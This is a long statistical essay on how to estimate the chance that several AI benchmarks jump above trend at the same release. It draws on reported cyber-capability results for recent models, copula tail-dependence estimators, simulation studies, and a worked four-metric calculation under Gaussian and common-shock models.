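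The gain was uneven even within cybersecurity. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, and the improvement on those was clear. Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and no benchmark with room for improvement measured it on source code, so Epoch AI looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations had disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it reached about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the model's release.

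That series jumped, but the search effort also rose, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that its lead over earlier models was unclear. An analyst who used disclosed flaws as one metric and exploit benchmarks as another would record a joint jump caused partly by the extra spending on searches.

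*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also shows an uneven gain, with continued improvement on contests where a model must retrieve a hidden piece of text and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The institute had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for AI's cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond even the faster trend, and that the institute could not say whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump. Two developers exceeding the trend at about the same time might point to a common shock, but the estimated trend may simply have been too slow.

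The commentator thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend once you account for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models effectively did. The disagreement over whether Mythos broke the trend is about what the trend should include. An advance that comes from size still counts when estimating the chance that metrics jump for any reason.

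All of these measurements concern cybersecurity, so they cannot show whether Mythos Preview was equally far ahead in mathematics or general knowledge. Launch announcements cover more fields, but they usually report records rather than residuals. In its launch statement for Claude Fable 5, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic says that the model leads on nearly all tested benchmarks. A new flagship exactly on trend would do the same, because every metric on a rising trend eventually passes its old record. A long lead does not prove a jump either. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after March 2023, longer than any later model up to July 2026, but slow progress by rivals could explain part of that.

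GPT-6 Astra's results show how hard it is to compare gains across fields. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) gives scores on two tests of exploiting software flaws, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and on a test of computer use, OSWorld 2.0:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | No finite value |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 0.53 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | 0.32 |

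The perfect score on ExploitBench has no finite logit, so the size of that gain is undefined. The ExploitGym figure depends on the assumed ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that a model can fully exploit only about 65% of the flaws in that benchmark, and using 65% as the maximum changes the gain to 0.76 logits. OpenAI also reports that the new model needed about 47% less time per task on OSWorld 2.0, which the score does not measure.

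These are gains over one earlier model, and turning them into residuals would require a trend for each benchmark. The two exploit benchmarks measure nearly the same skill, so high scores on both are closer to one advance than two. Together with GPT-6 Astra's record in mathematics and weaker results in software engineering on Epoch AI's scales, these gains suggest a partial advance but do not establish a jump in any of these fields.

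### Data that could measure tail dependence

None of these studies estimates λ. The studies of levels cover hundreds or thousands of models but don't measure surprises, and the studies that do measure surprises cover only one or two events.

A direct estimate would need a table with one row for each major release and one column for each metric. The metrics would share no questions, and each benchmark would have room for improvement over the whole period. One organisation would test every model in the same way, including models that predate the benchmark. For each release, the analyst would fit the trend only to earlier models and record how far the new one landed from it. The analyst would then calculate what share of the releases in the top 5% on one metric were also in the top 5% on another, and repeat this at several thresholds to see whether the share falls as the definition of a jump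 becomes stricter.

The table should also keep the answers to individual questions, so the analyst can estimate how much of each residual is luck. On a test of 100 independent questions, a model with an expected score of 50% will typically miss that figure by about 5 points. If luck adds as much variation as real surprises do on each of two benchmarks, a true correlation of 0.6 between the surprises will appear as 0.3, and real joint jumps will look like jumps on only one benchmark.

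Zhu's published data could support a first attempt, since the leaderboard has release dates and scores on nine of the benchmarks for 409 configurations. An analyst could keep one configuration of each flagship model, remove the date trend and count how often two benchmarks' residuals are both in their top 10%. Comparing that count with the prediction of a Gaussian copula would test whether the benchmarks' upper tails are more closely linked than their correlation implies. This would provide evidence about the releases furthest above trend, which a correlation across all models does not isolate, but it would not give λ, which is a limit at much higher thresholds.

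## How little a short series reveals, and what can be added

Suppose an analyst has date-adjusted residuals on two benchmarks for 30 releases and counts a residual above the 90th percentile as a jump. Each benchmark then has three jumps. Zero, one, two or three releases can be jumps on both benchmarks, so a raw estimate of λ can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

None of these results would settle much. If the benchmarks share one of their three jumps, the estimated chance that a jump in one coincides with a jump in the other is 1/3. Treating the three jumps as independent trials gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 91%. Two unrelated benchmarks would share at least one of their top three releases 28% of the time. Sharing none doesn't show that the benchmarks jump separately, since this would happen about one time in eight even if the true chance of sharing each jump were 50%.

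### The main estimators

The counting estimator divides the number of releases above the threshold on both metrics by the number above it on one. The secant estimator looks different:

λ = 2 − (1 − C(t, t)) / (1 − t)

Here C(t, t) is the share of releases at or below percentile t on both metrics. With ranks, the formula gives the same number as counting. If the two benchmarks share one jump, five of the 30 releases are above the threshold on at least one benchmark, and the formula gives 2 − (5/30)/(3/30) = 1/3.

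The logarithmic estimator uses the same count in another way:

λ = 2 − ln C(t, t) / ln t

The formula's four possible values in the example are −0.12, 0.27, 0.64 and 1. If the metrics are independent or have an extreme value copula, the formula has the right value at every threshold, so the analyst can use a lower threshold without adding bias. For other copulas, a lower threshold does add bias.

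Capéraà, Fougères and Genest proposed an estimator, usually called CFG, that needs no threshold. Let a and b be the negative logarithms of a release's two percentiles. The estimator then simplifies to

λ = 2 − exp(average of ½ × |ln(a/b)|)

The formula uses every release, which makes the result stable, but it is valid only for extreme value copulas. It gives 0.57 for the six invented releases in the section on copulas, even though no percentile in that record is above the 86th. That figure therefore comes from ordinary releases and an assumption about how they relate to extreme ones.

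Ferreira (2011), in *A new estimator for the tail-dependence coefficient*, proposed another estimator that uses the whole sample:

λ = 3 − 1 / (1 − average of the larger percentile)

It is one of the few estimators tested on very short records. In simulated samples of 50, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.13, compared with 0.18 to 0.20 for the counting estimator. However, all three models in the simulations had extreme value copulas, as the formula assumes.

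*Tail-weighted dependence measures with limit being the tail dependence coefficient* (Lee, Joe and Krupskii, 2017) includes a measure that is algebraically the same as Ferreira's formula, and its results show how the formula behaves when that assumption is false. For copulas with a Kendall's τ of 0.3, the measure equals 0.37 for both the Gaussian and the Frank, whose true λ is 0, and 0.38 for the Gumbel, whose true λ is 0.38. The formula therefore measures overall dependence, which matches λ only when the copula is of the right type.

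### Bias against variance

As with Longin and Solnik's correlations, a high threshold makes the counting estimate vary widely from sample to sample, while a low one usually biases it upwards. Garcin and Nicolas (2023), in *Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient*, derived formulas for both errors. The bias is the gap between λ and the true chance at the chosen threshold. For a symmetric copula and a large number of releases n, the variance is approximately

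[δ(1 − δ) + 2(1 − t)h(th − 2δ) + 2h²(δ − t²)] / (n(1 − t)²)

where δ is C(t, t) and h is half the rate at which δ rises with t.

The table applies these formulas to 30 releases from a Gumbel copula with a λ of 0.41. The figures are approximate because 30 releases is a small sample. The last column combines bias and random variation.

| Threshold | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error |
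|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80th percentile | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 70th percentile | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The 80th percentile gives the smallest error in the table. But at that threshold, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 gives an average estimate of 0.44, although its λ is zero. The difference from the Gumbel figure of 0.51 is less than half a standard deviation, so one short record isn't enough to distinguish the two copulas. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 with the threshold kept at the 90th percentile would take about 720 releases.

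The best threshold depends on the unknown copula, so analysts often look for a range of thresholds over which the estimate barely changes. The plateau-finding algorithm of Frahm and colleagues automates this by smoothing the estimates, finding the first flat stretch and averaging the values there. With 30 releases, that stretch would contain only five neighbouring thresholds. Garcin and Nicolas instead choose the threshold that minimises the estimated error, using a copula fitted mainly to the tail. The two methods performed about equally well in simulations with at least 500 observations. With either method, all the estimators became strongly biased on Gaussian data, where λ is zero, as the correlation rose.

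### Simulations in which λ is known

Frahm and colleagues compared the estimators on 1,000 samples of each size from each of four distributions. All four had a τ of 1/3, but one had a λ of zero and the other three had a λ of 0.44. The table gives the average estimates for the distribution with no tail dependence and for a Student t distribution.

| Estimator | λ = 0, 250 observations | λ = 0, 5,000 observations | λ = 0.44, 250 observations | λ = 0.44, 5,000 observations |
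|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Secant | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Logarithmic | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Fitted t copula | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

All four estimators did well when λ was 0.44. When λ was zero, their estimates still showed tail dependence, and more data made the CFG estimate more misleading because its average error stayed at 0.36 while its standard deviation fell from 0.044 to 0.010. An analyst with 5,000 observations would report a narrow interval around about 0.36 when the true value was zero.

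A plot may not reveal whether data are tail dependent. Frahm and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a mixture of two normal distributions, which has a tail dependence coefficient (λ) of zero, and 2,000 from a Gumbel copula with a λ of 0.64. The two plots looked much the same, and the logarithmic estimator gave nearly equal values for both samples at every threshold. Data on AI releases could mislead in the same way if a few releases come from a different regime.

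A poor choice of marginal distributions can also hide real tail dependence. In another example, Frahm and colleagues took 3,000 points with a Gumbel copula and heavy-tailed marginal distributions, then converted them to percentiles as if the marginal distributions were normal. Nearly all visible sign of upper tail dependence disappeared. Ranking the observations avoids this problem.

Serinaldi, Bárdossy and Kilsby (2014), in *Upper tail dependence in rainfall extremes*, ran a broader test because earlier studies had each used only one level of overall correlation. They simulated Gaussian, Student t, Gumbel and Frank copulas at 20 values of τ between 0 and 1, drawing 1,000 samples of 1,000 observations for each combination. They repeated this with samples of 75 observations, a typical length for a record of yearly maximum rainfall or river flow.

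The CFG estimates followed the curve for extreme value copulas whichever copula had produced the data. τ alone predicted them almost exactly, so they added hardly any information about the tail. The counting estimator was only slightly better. With 1,000 observations, it correctly returned zero for the Gaussian copula only when τ was below 0.15, and for the Frank copula only when τ was below 0.4. With 75 observations, the bias and spread were larger, and Serinaldi and colleagues judged the estimates uninformative.

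They also tried a measure that doesn't involve a limit. The analyst marks each observation as above or below a threshold on each variable, then correlates the two lists of marks. This binary correlation had almost no bias. But joint extremes are so scarce that even with 1,000 observations, its 95% intervals at the highest thresholds covered the whole range from 0 to 1 for every copula except the Frank.

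These simulations are strong evidence against estimating λ directly from AI records. A sample of 75 is two and a half times as large as the 30 releases in the example. The simulated observations were also independent and drawn from an unchanging process, and AI releases are neither.

### Tests of tail independence

Frahm and colleagues recommend always testing for tail dependence before estimating λ. The usual test rejects the hypothesis that λ is zero if the data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis.

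Michael Falk and René Michel developed several tests for tail dependence between two metrics. For each release, the analyst expresses each metric's percentile as a fraction, takes the logarithms and adds them. The sum is close to zero when both values are very high. Among releases whose sum is within a small distance of zero, about a quarter should be within half that distance if the metrics are tail independent, and about half if they are tail dependent. The tests differ in how they compare the actual sums with these two patterns. A test by Zhengjun Zhang instead uses the largest ratios between the two metrics' exceedances.

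Serinaldi and colleagues checked the error rates of five such tests on samples of 1,000. At a τ of 0.5, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and chi-squared tests wrongly rejected tail independence for Gaussian data about as often as intended, 5% of the time. At very high correlations, their false rejection rate rose to about 50%, and the Neyman–Pearson and Zhang tests did worse. For Student t data with a τ of 0.5, the best tests detected tail dependence only about 60% of the time. Detection was much better for the Gumbel copula, the type of copula Falk and Michel designed their tests for. Fisher's test could not distinguish tail dependence from tail independence at any correlation.

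The tests' performance worsened rapidly as samples shrank, and they often returned no result because too few observations passed the threshold. They would also return no result with 30 releases. Serinaldi and colleagues set the threshold for the sum of logarithms at −0.1. With percentiles calculated from 30 ranks, a release could pass only by ranking first on both metrics, or first on one and second on the other. At most two releases can do this, far too few to compare the two patterns.

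Failing to reject tail independence in a short AI record provides almost no evidence that metrics jump separately, because the test would nearly always give that result or no result at all.

### A second look at European rainfall

In 2008 Serinaldi estimated λ for rainfall at 35 gauges in Umbria, in central Italy, and found that it fell with distance. The 2014 paper reconsidered those results and added 287 daily rainfall series from central and eastern Europe, most of them covering about 40 years. The curves fitted to half-hourly rain in Umbria also matched daily rain at distances of up to 3,000 kilometres. We would expect this if the estimates mainly reflect overall correlation, but it is suspicious for a property of extremes.

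The formal tests gave little support for tail dependence. In Umbria, only the Neyman–Pearson test rejected tail independence for a substantial share of gauge pairs, and only in the autumn and full-year data. In the simulations, this test rejected tail independence too often when the data were Gaussian. The binary correlations were mostly at or below the level expected under a Gaussian copula. Short summer storms were a possible exception, but for them the data could not distinguish a Gaussian copula from an extreme value copula.

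Serinaldi and colleagues also examined groups of three locations, using the eight possible combinations of being above or below a threshold. Rainfall at the three locations was more closely linked than a Gaussian model with the same pairwise correlations implied. The model also underestimated the average rain falling on three places together, except when they added up rain over longer periods. A Gaussian model could likewise underestimate how closely three or four AI metrics are linked.

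### False alarms when progress speeds up

In one comparable check from AI research, Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores in a world where AI capability suddenly starts to improve twice as fast, then tested how soon they could detect the change with their index. They fitted two connected straight lines to the best models' scores, estimated the date of the break from the data, and counted an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

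With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

This speed came with a high rate of false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still found one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real acceleration were under way in 10% of the cases an analyst examined, and the method always found it, only 23% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

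On real data, the method put the break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just below the detection threshold of two. Other evidence supports an acceleration around that time, but this result alone could easily be a false alarm.

Requiring four metrics to accelerate together would cut the false alarm rate from 38% to about 2% if their errors were independent. If the four metrics shared the same models and badly fitted trend, the rate could stay as high as 38%. So an analyst needs to know the dependence between the errors as well as between the real jumps.

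### Assuming a family of copulas

When data are scarce, one can fit a copula family to all the releases and calculate λ from the family's formula. This gives a stable estimate, and Frahm and colleagues suggest it for small samples, by which they mean about 250 observations. As with any fitted copula, however, the choice of family determines the tail.

To measure the error from assuming the wrong copula, Garcin and Nicolas fitted a Gumbel copula to data from several distributions. It was the best estimator overall when the data came from a Gumbel copula, but the worst when they came from an uncorrelated Student t distribution with one or two degrees of freedom. The t distribution has a λ of 0.29 with one degree of freedom and 0.18 with two, whereas a Gumbel copula with no overall correlation has a λ of zero, so it misses the joint extremes entirely.

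More data do not remove the problem. Lee and colleagues studied the loss and the insurer's handling cost for 1,466 insurance claims. Three copulas fitted almost equally well by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

| Copula | AIC (lower is better) | Kendall's τ | Upper λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Archimedean copula with two parameters | 8541.0 | 0.303 | 0.273 |
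| Galambos | 8541.7 | 0.301 | 0.372 |
| Gumbel | 8543.0 | 0.299 | 0.375 |

The copulas give nearly the same overall dependence but different values of λ. Even when the choice was limited to copulas with some upper tail dependence, a sample almost 50 times as long as the 30 releases was too short to show which value was right.

A partial remedy is to fit the copula family only to the tail. For observations outside the tail, Garcin and Nicolas use only the fact that they are outside, and the fitted copula only helps to choose the threshold for the count. Their results then depended much less on whether the Gumbel family was right. But a record of 30 releases has very few observations in the tail.

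### Extrapolating from lower thresholds

An analyst can also measure dependence at several moderate thresholds and project the trend to higher ones. Lee and colleagues do this with a family of measures whose weight on high percentiles increases with a power, α. When α is 1, the measure is Ferreira's formula and describes overall dependence. As α increases without limit, the measure approaches the tail dependence coefficient, λ.

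| Copula with τ = 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 20 | α = 100 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Gumbel | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Their method calculates the measure for powers from 10 to 20, fits a curve to the results and takes the value the curve approaches. In simulations with a τ of 0.5, this worked well for the Frank copula, where the typical error fell from 0.078 with 500 observations to 0.025 with 2,000. For the Gaussian copula, the typical error was 0.330 with 500 observations and 0.342 with 2,000. In the Gaussian case, the measure falls so slowly between powers of 10 and 20 that it seems to be levelling off well above zero.

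Random error would be a problem for short AI records even before the extrapolation. At a power of 20, the Gumbel and Gaussian copulas differ by 0.18. The standard errors are 0.05 to 0.06 with 500 observations, which implies roughly 0.20 to 0.25 with 30, larger than the difference between the copulas.

Lee and colleagues conclude that, unless the sample is very large, measures that emphasise the tail are more informative than λ. This advice also suits a study of AI jumps, because a jump is defined by a stated threshold. Projecting from the 80th percentile to the 95th still requires an assumption about how the dependence changes, but a much milder one than projecting to the limit that defines λ.

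### Pooling

An analyst can pool data from other series, as Farmer and Lafond did with their forecast errors. To study joint jumps, the analyst could collect many pairs of technologies and count how often both technologies in a pair jump in the same year.

With three exceedances and a true chance of 30%, the standard error of the estimated chance is about 26 percentage points. With 20 such pairs, and therefore 60 exceedances, it falls to about 6 points.

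Pooling assumes that the pairs are alike. If half the pairs have a chance of 10% and half have 50%, the pooled estimate will be close to 30% and wrong for all of them. Pairs observed over the same years are also not independent. For example, a jump in energy prices could move many manufacturing costs at once, so pooling 20 pairs might count the same event 20 times.

Partial pooling relaxes the first assumption. It pulls each pair's own estimate towards the group average, giving the pair's estimate a weight of

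B / (B + S)

where B is the variance of the true chances between pairs and S is the sampling variance of one pair's estimate. Suppose that the average is 30% and the true chances have a standard deviation of 20 points. With three exceedances, S is 0.07 and the weight is 0.04/0.11, or 36%. A pair that shared two of its three jumps would then have an estimate of 43% instead of 67%.

This is a reasonable compromise when the pairs come from a suitable group. For AI, the most relevant group would be other pairs of benchmarks, but those share models, developers and training methods. Older technologies provide more independent evidence, but the process behind their progress may be quite different.

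### Priors on dependence

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, and updates it with the data. For the chance that one metric jumps given that another has, a convenient prior acts like a set of imaginary earlier observations. The analyst adds the real jumps to these and recalculates the share in which both metrics jumped. The table shows the estimate for two metrics with three jumps each.

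| Prior | Before the data | None shared | One shared | All three shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to 1 shared jump out of 10 | 10% | 8% | 15% | 31% |
| Equivalent to 4 shared jumps out of 10 | 40% | 31% | 38% | 54% |
| Every value from 0 to 100% equally likely | 50% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

If the metrics share one jump, the estimate is 15% or 38%, depending on which of the first two priors the analyst chose. The data change each figure by only a few points. Stating the prior at least makes the assumption visible, whereas choosing a copula family can hide it.

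The third prior assumes strong dependence from the start, although it looks neutral. Its average is 50%, whereas independent metrics would have a chance of 10% at the 90th percentile. The effect grows with more metrics. To find the chance that four metrics all jump, the analyst multiplies the first metric's 10% by three conditional chances. If each of these has its own flat prior, the average joint probability before any data arrive is 1 in 80, compared with 1 in 10,000 under independence.

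A better approach is to set the prior on quantities that the analyst can compare with outside evidence, then check how often it implies the joint jump would occur. If that frequency seems absurd, the analyst should revise the prior before looking at the residuals, because revising it afterwards would use the same data twice.

### Structured expert judgement

Experts may know things that the scores don't record, such as whether a new training method applies to many kinds of task. Structured expert judgement is a way to collect and test such opinions. The analyst first asks each expert for a best guess and a range on questions from the same field whose answers the analyst can check. The analyst then gives more weight on the questions of interest to experts whose ranges contained the right answer about as often as they claimed.

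Testing experts on questions with known answers works better for single quantities than for joint extremes. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only five of ten answers is almost certainly overconfident, so ten questions can be enough to reveal a serious problem. But if the questions concern joint events that each have a 5% chance, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten occurs. The analyst would then have little basis for preferring an expert who said 5% to one who said 0.5%.

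Small errors in an expert's answers also multiply. In the first section, conditional chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave a joint jump at about one release in 190. If each of those chances should have been a third lower, the true figure would be about one in 640.

Asking more experts helps less than it seems if they rely on the same papers and share blind spots. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, ten equally accurate experts provide as much information as about 1.6 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.6)).

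Asking experts about causes is probably more useful than asking them about λ. They can say how often they expect a major new training method and which metrics it would raise. Lindskog and McNeil's storm rates also came partly from expert opinion. A common-shock model can then turn the experts' answers into a joint probability. Experts can also explain these answers and revise them when a new method appears, which is much harder to do with a single value of λ.

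### Averaging over models

When several models fit about equally well, the analyst can average their answers, weighting each by how well the model fits. A common rule sets the weights proportional to exp(−AIC/2). For the insurance claims, the three copulas receive weights of 48%, 34% and 18%, in the order of the table. The weighted average of λ is 0.325, close to the 0.331 that Lee and colleagues obtained by extrapolation, without choosing a copula family. The 95% interval for their estimate ran from 0.247 to 0.416, so the agreement is encouraging but does not confirm the value precisely.

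With only 30 releases, the models would fit almost equally well, so the weights would mostly reflect the analyst's initial opinion. Even in a larger sample, ordinary observations largely determine the weights. Averaging also can't correct an error that every model shares, so if all the candidates have a λ of zero, their average does too.

When models are averaged, the one with the strongest tail dependence tends to dominate the result, because the others contribute little at high thresholds. In the comparison of copulas with a τ of 1/3, if one metric exceeded its 99th percentile, the chance that the second did too was 3% under the Frank copula and 50% under the reversed Clayton. Equal weights give an average of about 26%, and reducing the reversed Clayton's weight to 10% lowers it to about 8%. The analyst should report the average with the separate figures and the weights, since neither copula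 implies a chance near 26%.

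## A worked estimate for four AI metrics

No AI record is long enough to show how often four metrics jump together, but an analyst can calculate the chance from assumptions and see which ones matter most. The calculation here uses four hypothetical metrics that share no test questions, such as benchmarks of mathematics, coding, science and computer use. Its inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates:

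- Each metric jumps at 5% of frontier releases, meaning releases that set a record for general capability.
- The residuals of every pair of metrics have a correlation of 0.5.
- There are eight frontier releases a year, and the jumps at one release are independent of those at the others.

The 5% threshold is a choice. For the ECI, Epoch AI publishes a band that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time, so about 5% of such models should score above its upper edge. On 9 June 2026 that edge was 166.90, about 5 points above the trend. The other metrics would need their own bands.

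The correlation is much less certain. Roughly adjusting Zhu's figures in the section on benchmark data gave a value just under 0.5, and Kearns found a mean of 0.48 after removing the effect of model size. Neither figure measures the correlation between surprises at the frontier. For the number of releases, Epoch AI's 13 record-setting reasoning models came out over 21 months, or about seven a year.

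### Bounds from the single probabilities

Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the lowest and highest joint probability that the single probabilities allow. For four events with probabilities p₁ to p₄, they are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ − 3) ≤ P(all four) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

The four metrics can't all jump together more often than the least frequent one jumps, so the upper bound on the joint probability is 5%. The joint probability is lowest when the metrics' failures to jump overlap as little as possible. If each metric jumped at 80% of releases, failures could cover at most 4 × 20%, or 80%, of releases, and all four metrics would have to jump at the other 20%. When each metric jumps at only 5% of releases, failures can cover every release, so the lower bound is zero.

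Assuming independence gives 0.000625%, which is almost at the bottom of this range. An analyst who assumes independence because nothing is known about dependence is therefore making a strong assumption.

### Narrowing the range with pairs

Suppose the analyst also knows that every pair of metrics jumps together at 1.22% of releases, which is the figure that a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 implies. When one metric jumps, a given other one then jumps 24% of the time. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, give a formula for the correlation between two such events, where π is the single probability and π₂ the pair probability:

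(π₂ − π²) / (π − π²) = (0.0122 − 0.0025) / (0.05 − 0.0025) = 0.20

A correlation of 0.5 between the residuals thus becomes a correlation of only 0.20 between the jumps.

The four metrics can't all jump together more often than any two of them do, so the upper bound falls from 5% to 1.22%. They reach this bound if no two metrics ever jump together unless all four do. The lower bound is still zero, because six separate causes could each make only one pair jump, a different pair for each cause, at 1.22% of releases. Each metric belongs to three pairs, so these causes would account for 3.66 of its 5 percentage points, and it could jump alone for the rest.

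For less symmetric cases, the analyst can list every pattern of jumps. Four metrics have 16 patterns, from no jumps to all four, each with an unknown probability. These probabilities must add up to 1 and reproduce the four single and six pair probabilities, which gives 11 equations for 16 unknowns. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) describes how a linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the highest joint probability that satisfies such equations. The program also shows whether the inputs can all be true together. If someone estimated that mathematics always jumps with coding, and coding always with science, but mathematics never with science, no set of pattern probabilities would fit.

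The same approach bounds the chance that at least three metrics jump. A release with three jumps contains three pairs that jumped together, and a release with four contains six. The six pair probabilities add up to 7.32%, so at most 7.32% / 3 = 2.44% of releases can have three or more jumps.

Even if every pair of metrics were independent, with each pair jumping together at 0.25% of releases, all four could also jump together at up to 0.25%. That is 400 times the rate under full independence. Checking pairs one at a time therefore can't rule out a joint probability much higher than full independence implies.

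### A Gaussian copula

To get a single number from this range, the analyst has to choose a model. In the one-factor version of the Gaussian copula, each metric's residual, converted to the standard bell curve, is

Xᵢ = √0.5 × Y + √0.5 × εᵢ

Y is the shared factor, and εᵢ is the metric's own noise. A metric jumps when Xᵢ exceeds 1.645, the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution. If the factor has the value y, the chance of a jump is Φ(y − 2.326), where Φ converts a standard normal value to its percentile and 2.326 is 1.645 divided by √0.5. The metrics are independent once the factor is known, so the chance that all four jump is Φ(y − 2.326)⁴.

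| Factor, in standard deviations | Chance that a given metric jumps | Chance that all four jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.000001% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.007% |
| 2 | 37% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 32% |
| 4 | 95% | 82% |

The analyst then averages over all values of the factor, weighting each by its probability density φ(y). For any k of the metrics,

P(all k jump) = ∫ Φ(y − 2.326)ᵏ φ(y) dy

This has no simple closed form, but it is quick to compute numerically. The answer is 5% for one metric, 1.22% for two, 0.50% for three and 0.26% for four. Most joint jumps come from releases with a factor between 2 and 3.5, because higher values are rare and lower ones seldom make all four metrics jump.

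We can also use the chain of conditional chances from the first section. If one metric jumps, a second metric also jumps 24% of the time. If both jump, a third does so 41% of the time, and if all three jump, the fourth does so 52% of the time. Multiplying these by the initial 5% again gives 0.26%, or about one release in 390. This is more than 400 times the figure under independence.

### The same pairs with a common shock

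Now take a common-shock model, the kind that Lindskog and McNeil applied to storm losses. Suppose that a shock occurs at 1.31% of releases and triggers a jump in each metric with probability 0.90. A metric that the shock does not trigger can still jump for its own reasons, with probability 0.0387 at any release. At a release with a shock, each metric therefore jumps with probability

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.0387 = 0.9039

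The probabilities for one metric, for a given pair and for all four are

0.0131 × 0.9039 + 0.9869 × 0.0387 = 0.0500

0.0131 × 0.9039² + 0.9869 × 0.0387² = 0.0122

0.0131 × 0.9039⁴ + 0.9869 × 0.0387⁴ = 0.0087

The probabilities for single metrics and pairs match those of the Gaussian model, but all four metrics now jump together at about 0.87% of releases instead of 0.26%. An analyst who knew exactly how often each metric jumped and how often each pair jumped together could not tell from those frequencies which figure is right.

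To see where the difference comes from, it helps to divide the releases by the number of metrics that jump.

| Metrics that jump | Gaussian | Common shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 84.3% |
| One | 10.3% | 13.6% |
| Two | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Three | 0.95% | 0.39% |
| Four | 0.26% | 0.87% |

Both models have the same total number of pairs of metrics that jump together. In the Gaussian model, many of these pairs come from releases at which only two or three metrics jump, but in the common-shock model, most come from releases at which all four jump, each of which contributes six pairs.

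Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe Loss Probabilities in Portfolio Credit Risk Models*, worked out how far apart such answers can be for models in which loans default independently once the state of the economy is known. Both models here have this form, with a shared factor or shock in place of the economy. They proved that if the probability of one loan defaulting and the probability of a pair defaulting together are fixed, the highest and lowest chances of many defaults come from models with only two states of the economy. Applied to the four metrics, their result gives a range from 0.07% to 1.06%.

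At the low end, about a fifth of releases are in a favourable state where each metric has a 24% chance of jumping, and no metric jumps at other releases. At the high end, a shock hits 1.06% of releases and makes all four metrics jump, and each metric has a 4% chance of jumping at other releases. A frequent, weak shared cause can therefore make pairs of metrics jump together as often as a rare, powerful one does, but make all four jump together far less often.

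Agreement between familiar models is not evidence that they are right. Babbs and Johnson considered 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default and a correlation of 7.66% between defaults. Three standard models put the chance of at least 200 defaults at 3.3% or 3.4%, but any value from zero to 14.1% was consistent with the same default rate and correlation. For at least 500 defaults, the models gave 0.04% to 0.11%, and the highest possible value was 1.8%.

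Something similar happens with the four metrics when other copulas have the same single and pair probabilities.

| Model | All four jump | At least three jump |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed Clayton | 0.24% | 1.20% |
| Gaussian | 0.26% | 1.21% |
| Gumbel | 0.64% | 1.22% |
| Common shock | 0.87% | 1.27% |

The reversed Clayton and Gaussian copulas give almost the same probability of a joint jump in all four metrics, although the tail dependence coefficient λ is 0.14 for the reversed Clayton and zero for the Gaussian. Because λ is a limit, it does not determine how often all four metrics exceed their 95th percentiles together, even when the probability that two of them do so is known.

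The last column barely changes from model to model. Babbs and Johnson's result limits the chance of at least three jumps to between 0.97% and 1.49%, a far narrower range than the one for all four jumps. If at least three of four is enough for the analyst's purpose, using that criterion gives a much more dependable estimate.

### From one release to a year

If each release has a chance p of a joint jump, the chance of at least one joint jump in a year of eight independent releases is 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

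| Assumption | Per release | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.000625% | 0.005% |
| Gaussian copula | 0.26% | 2.0% |
| Common shock | 0.87% | 6.8% |
| Perfect dependence | 5% | 34% |

Joint jumps occur about once every 48 years on average under the Gaussian copula and about once every 14 years under the common-shock model. Neither period is a forecast, since AI development is unlikely to follow one stable process for that long.

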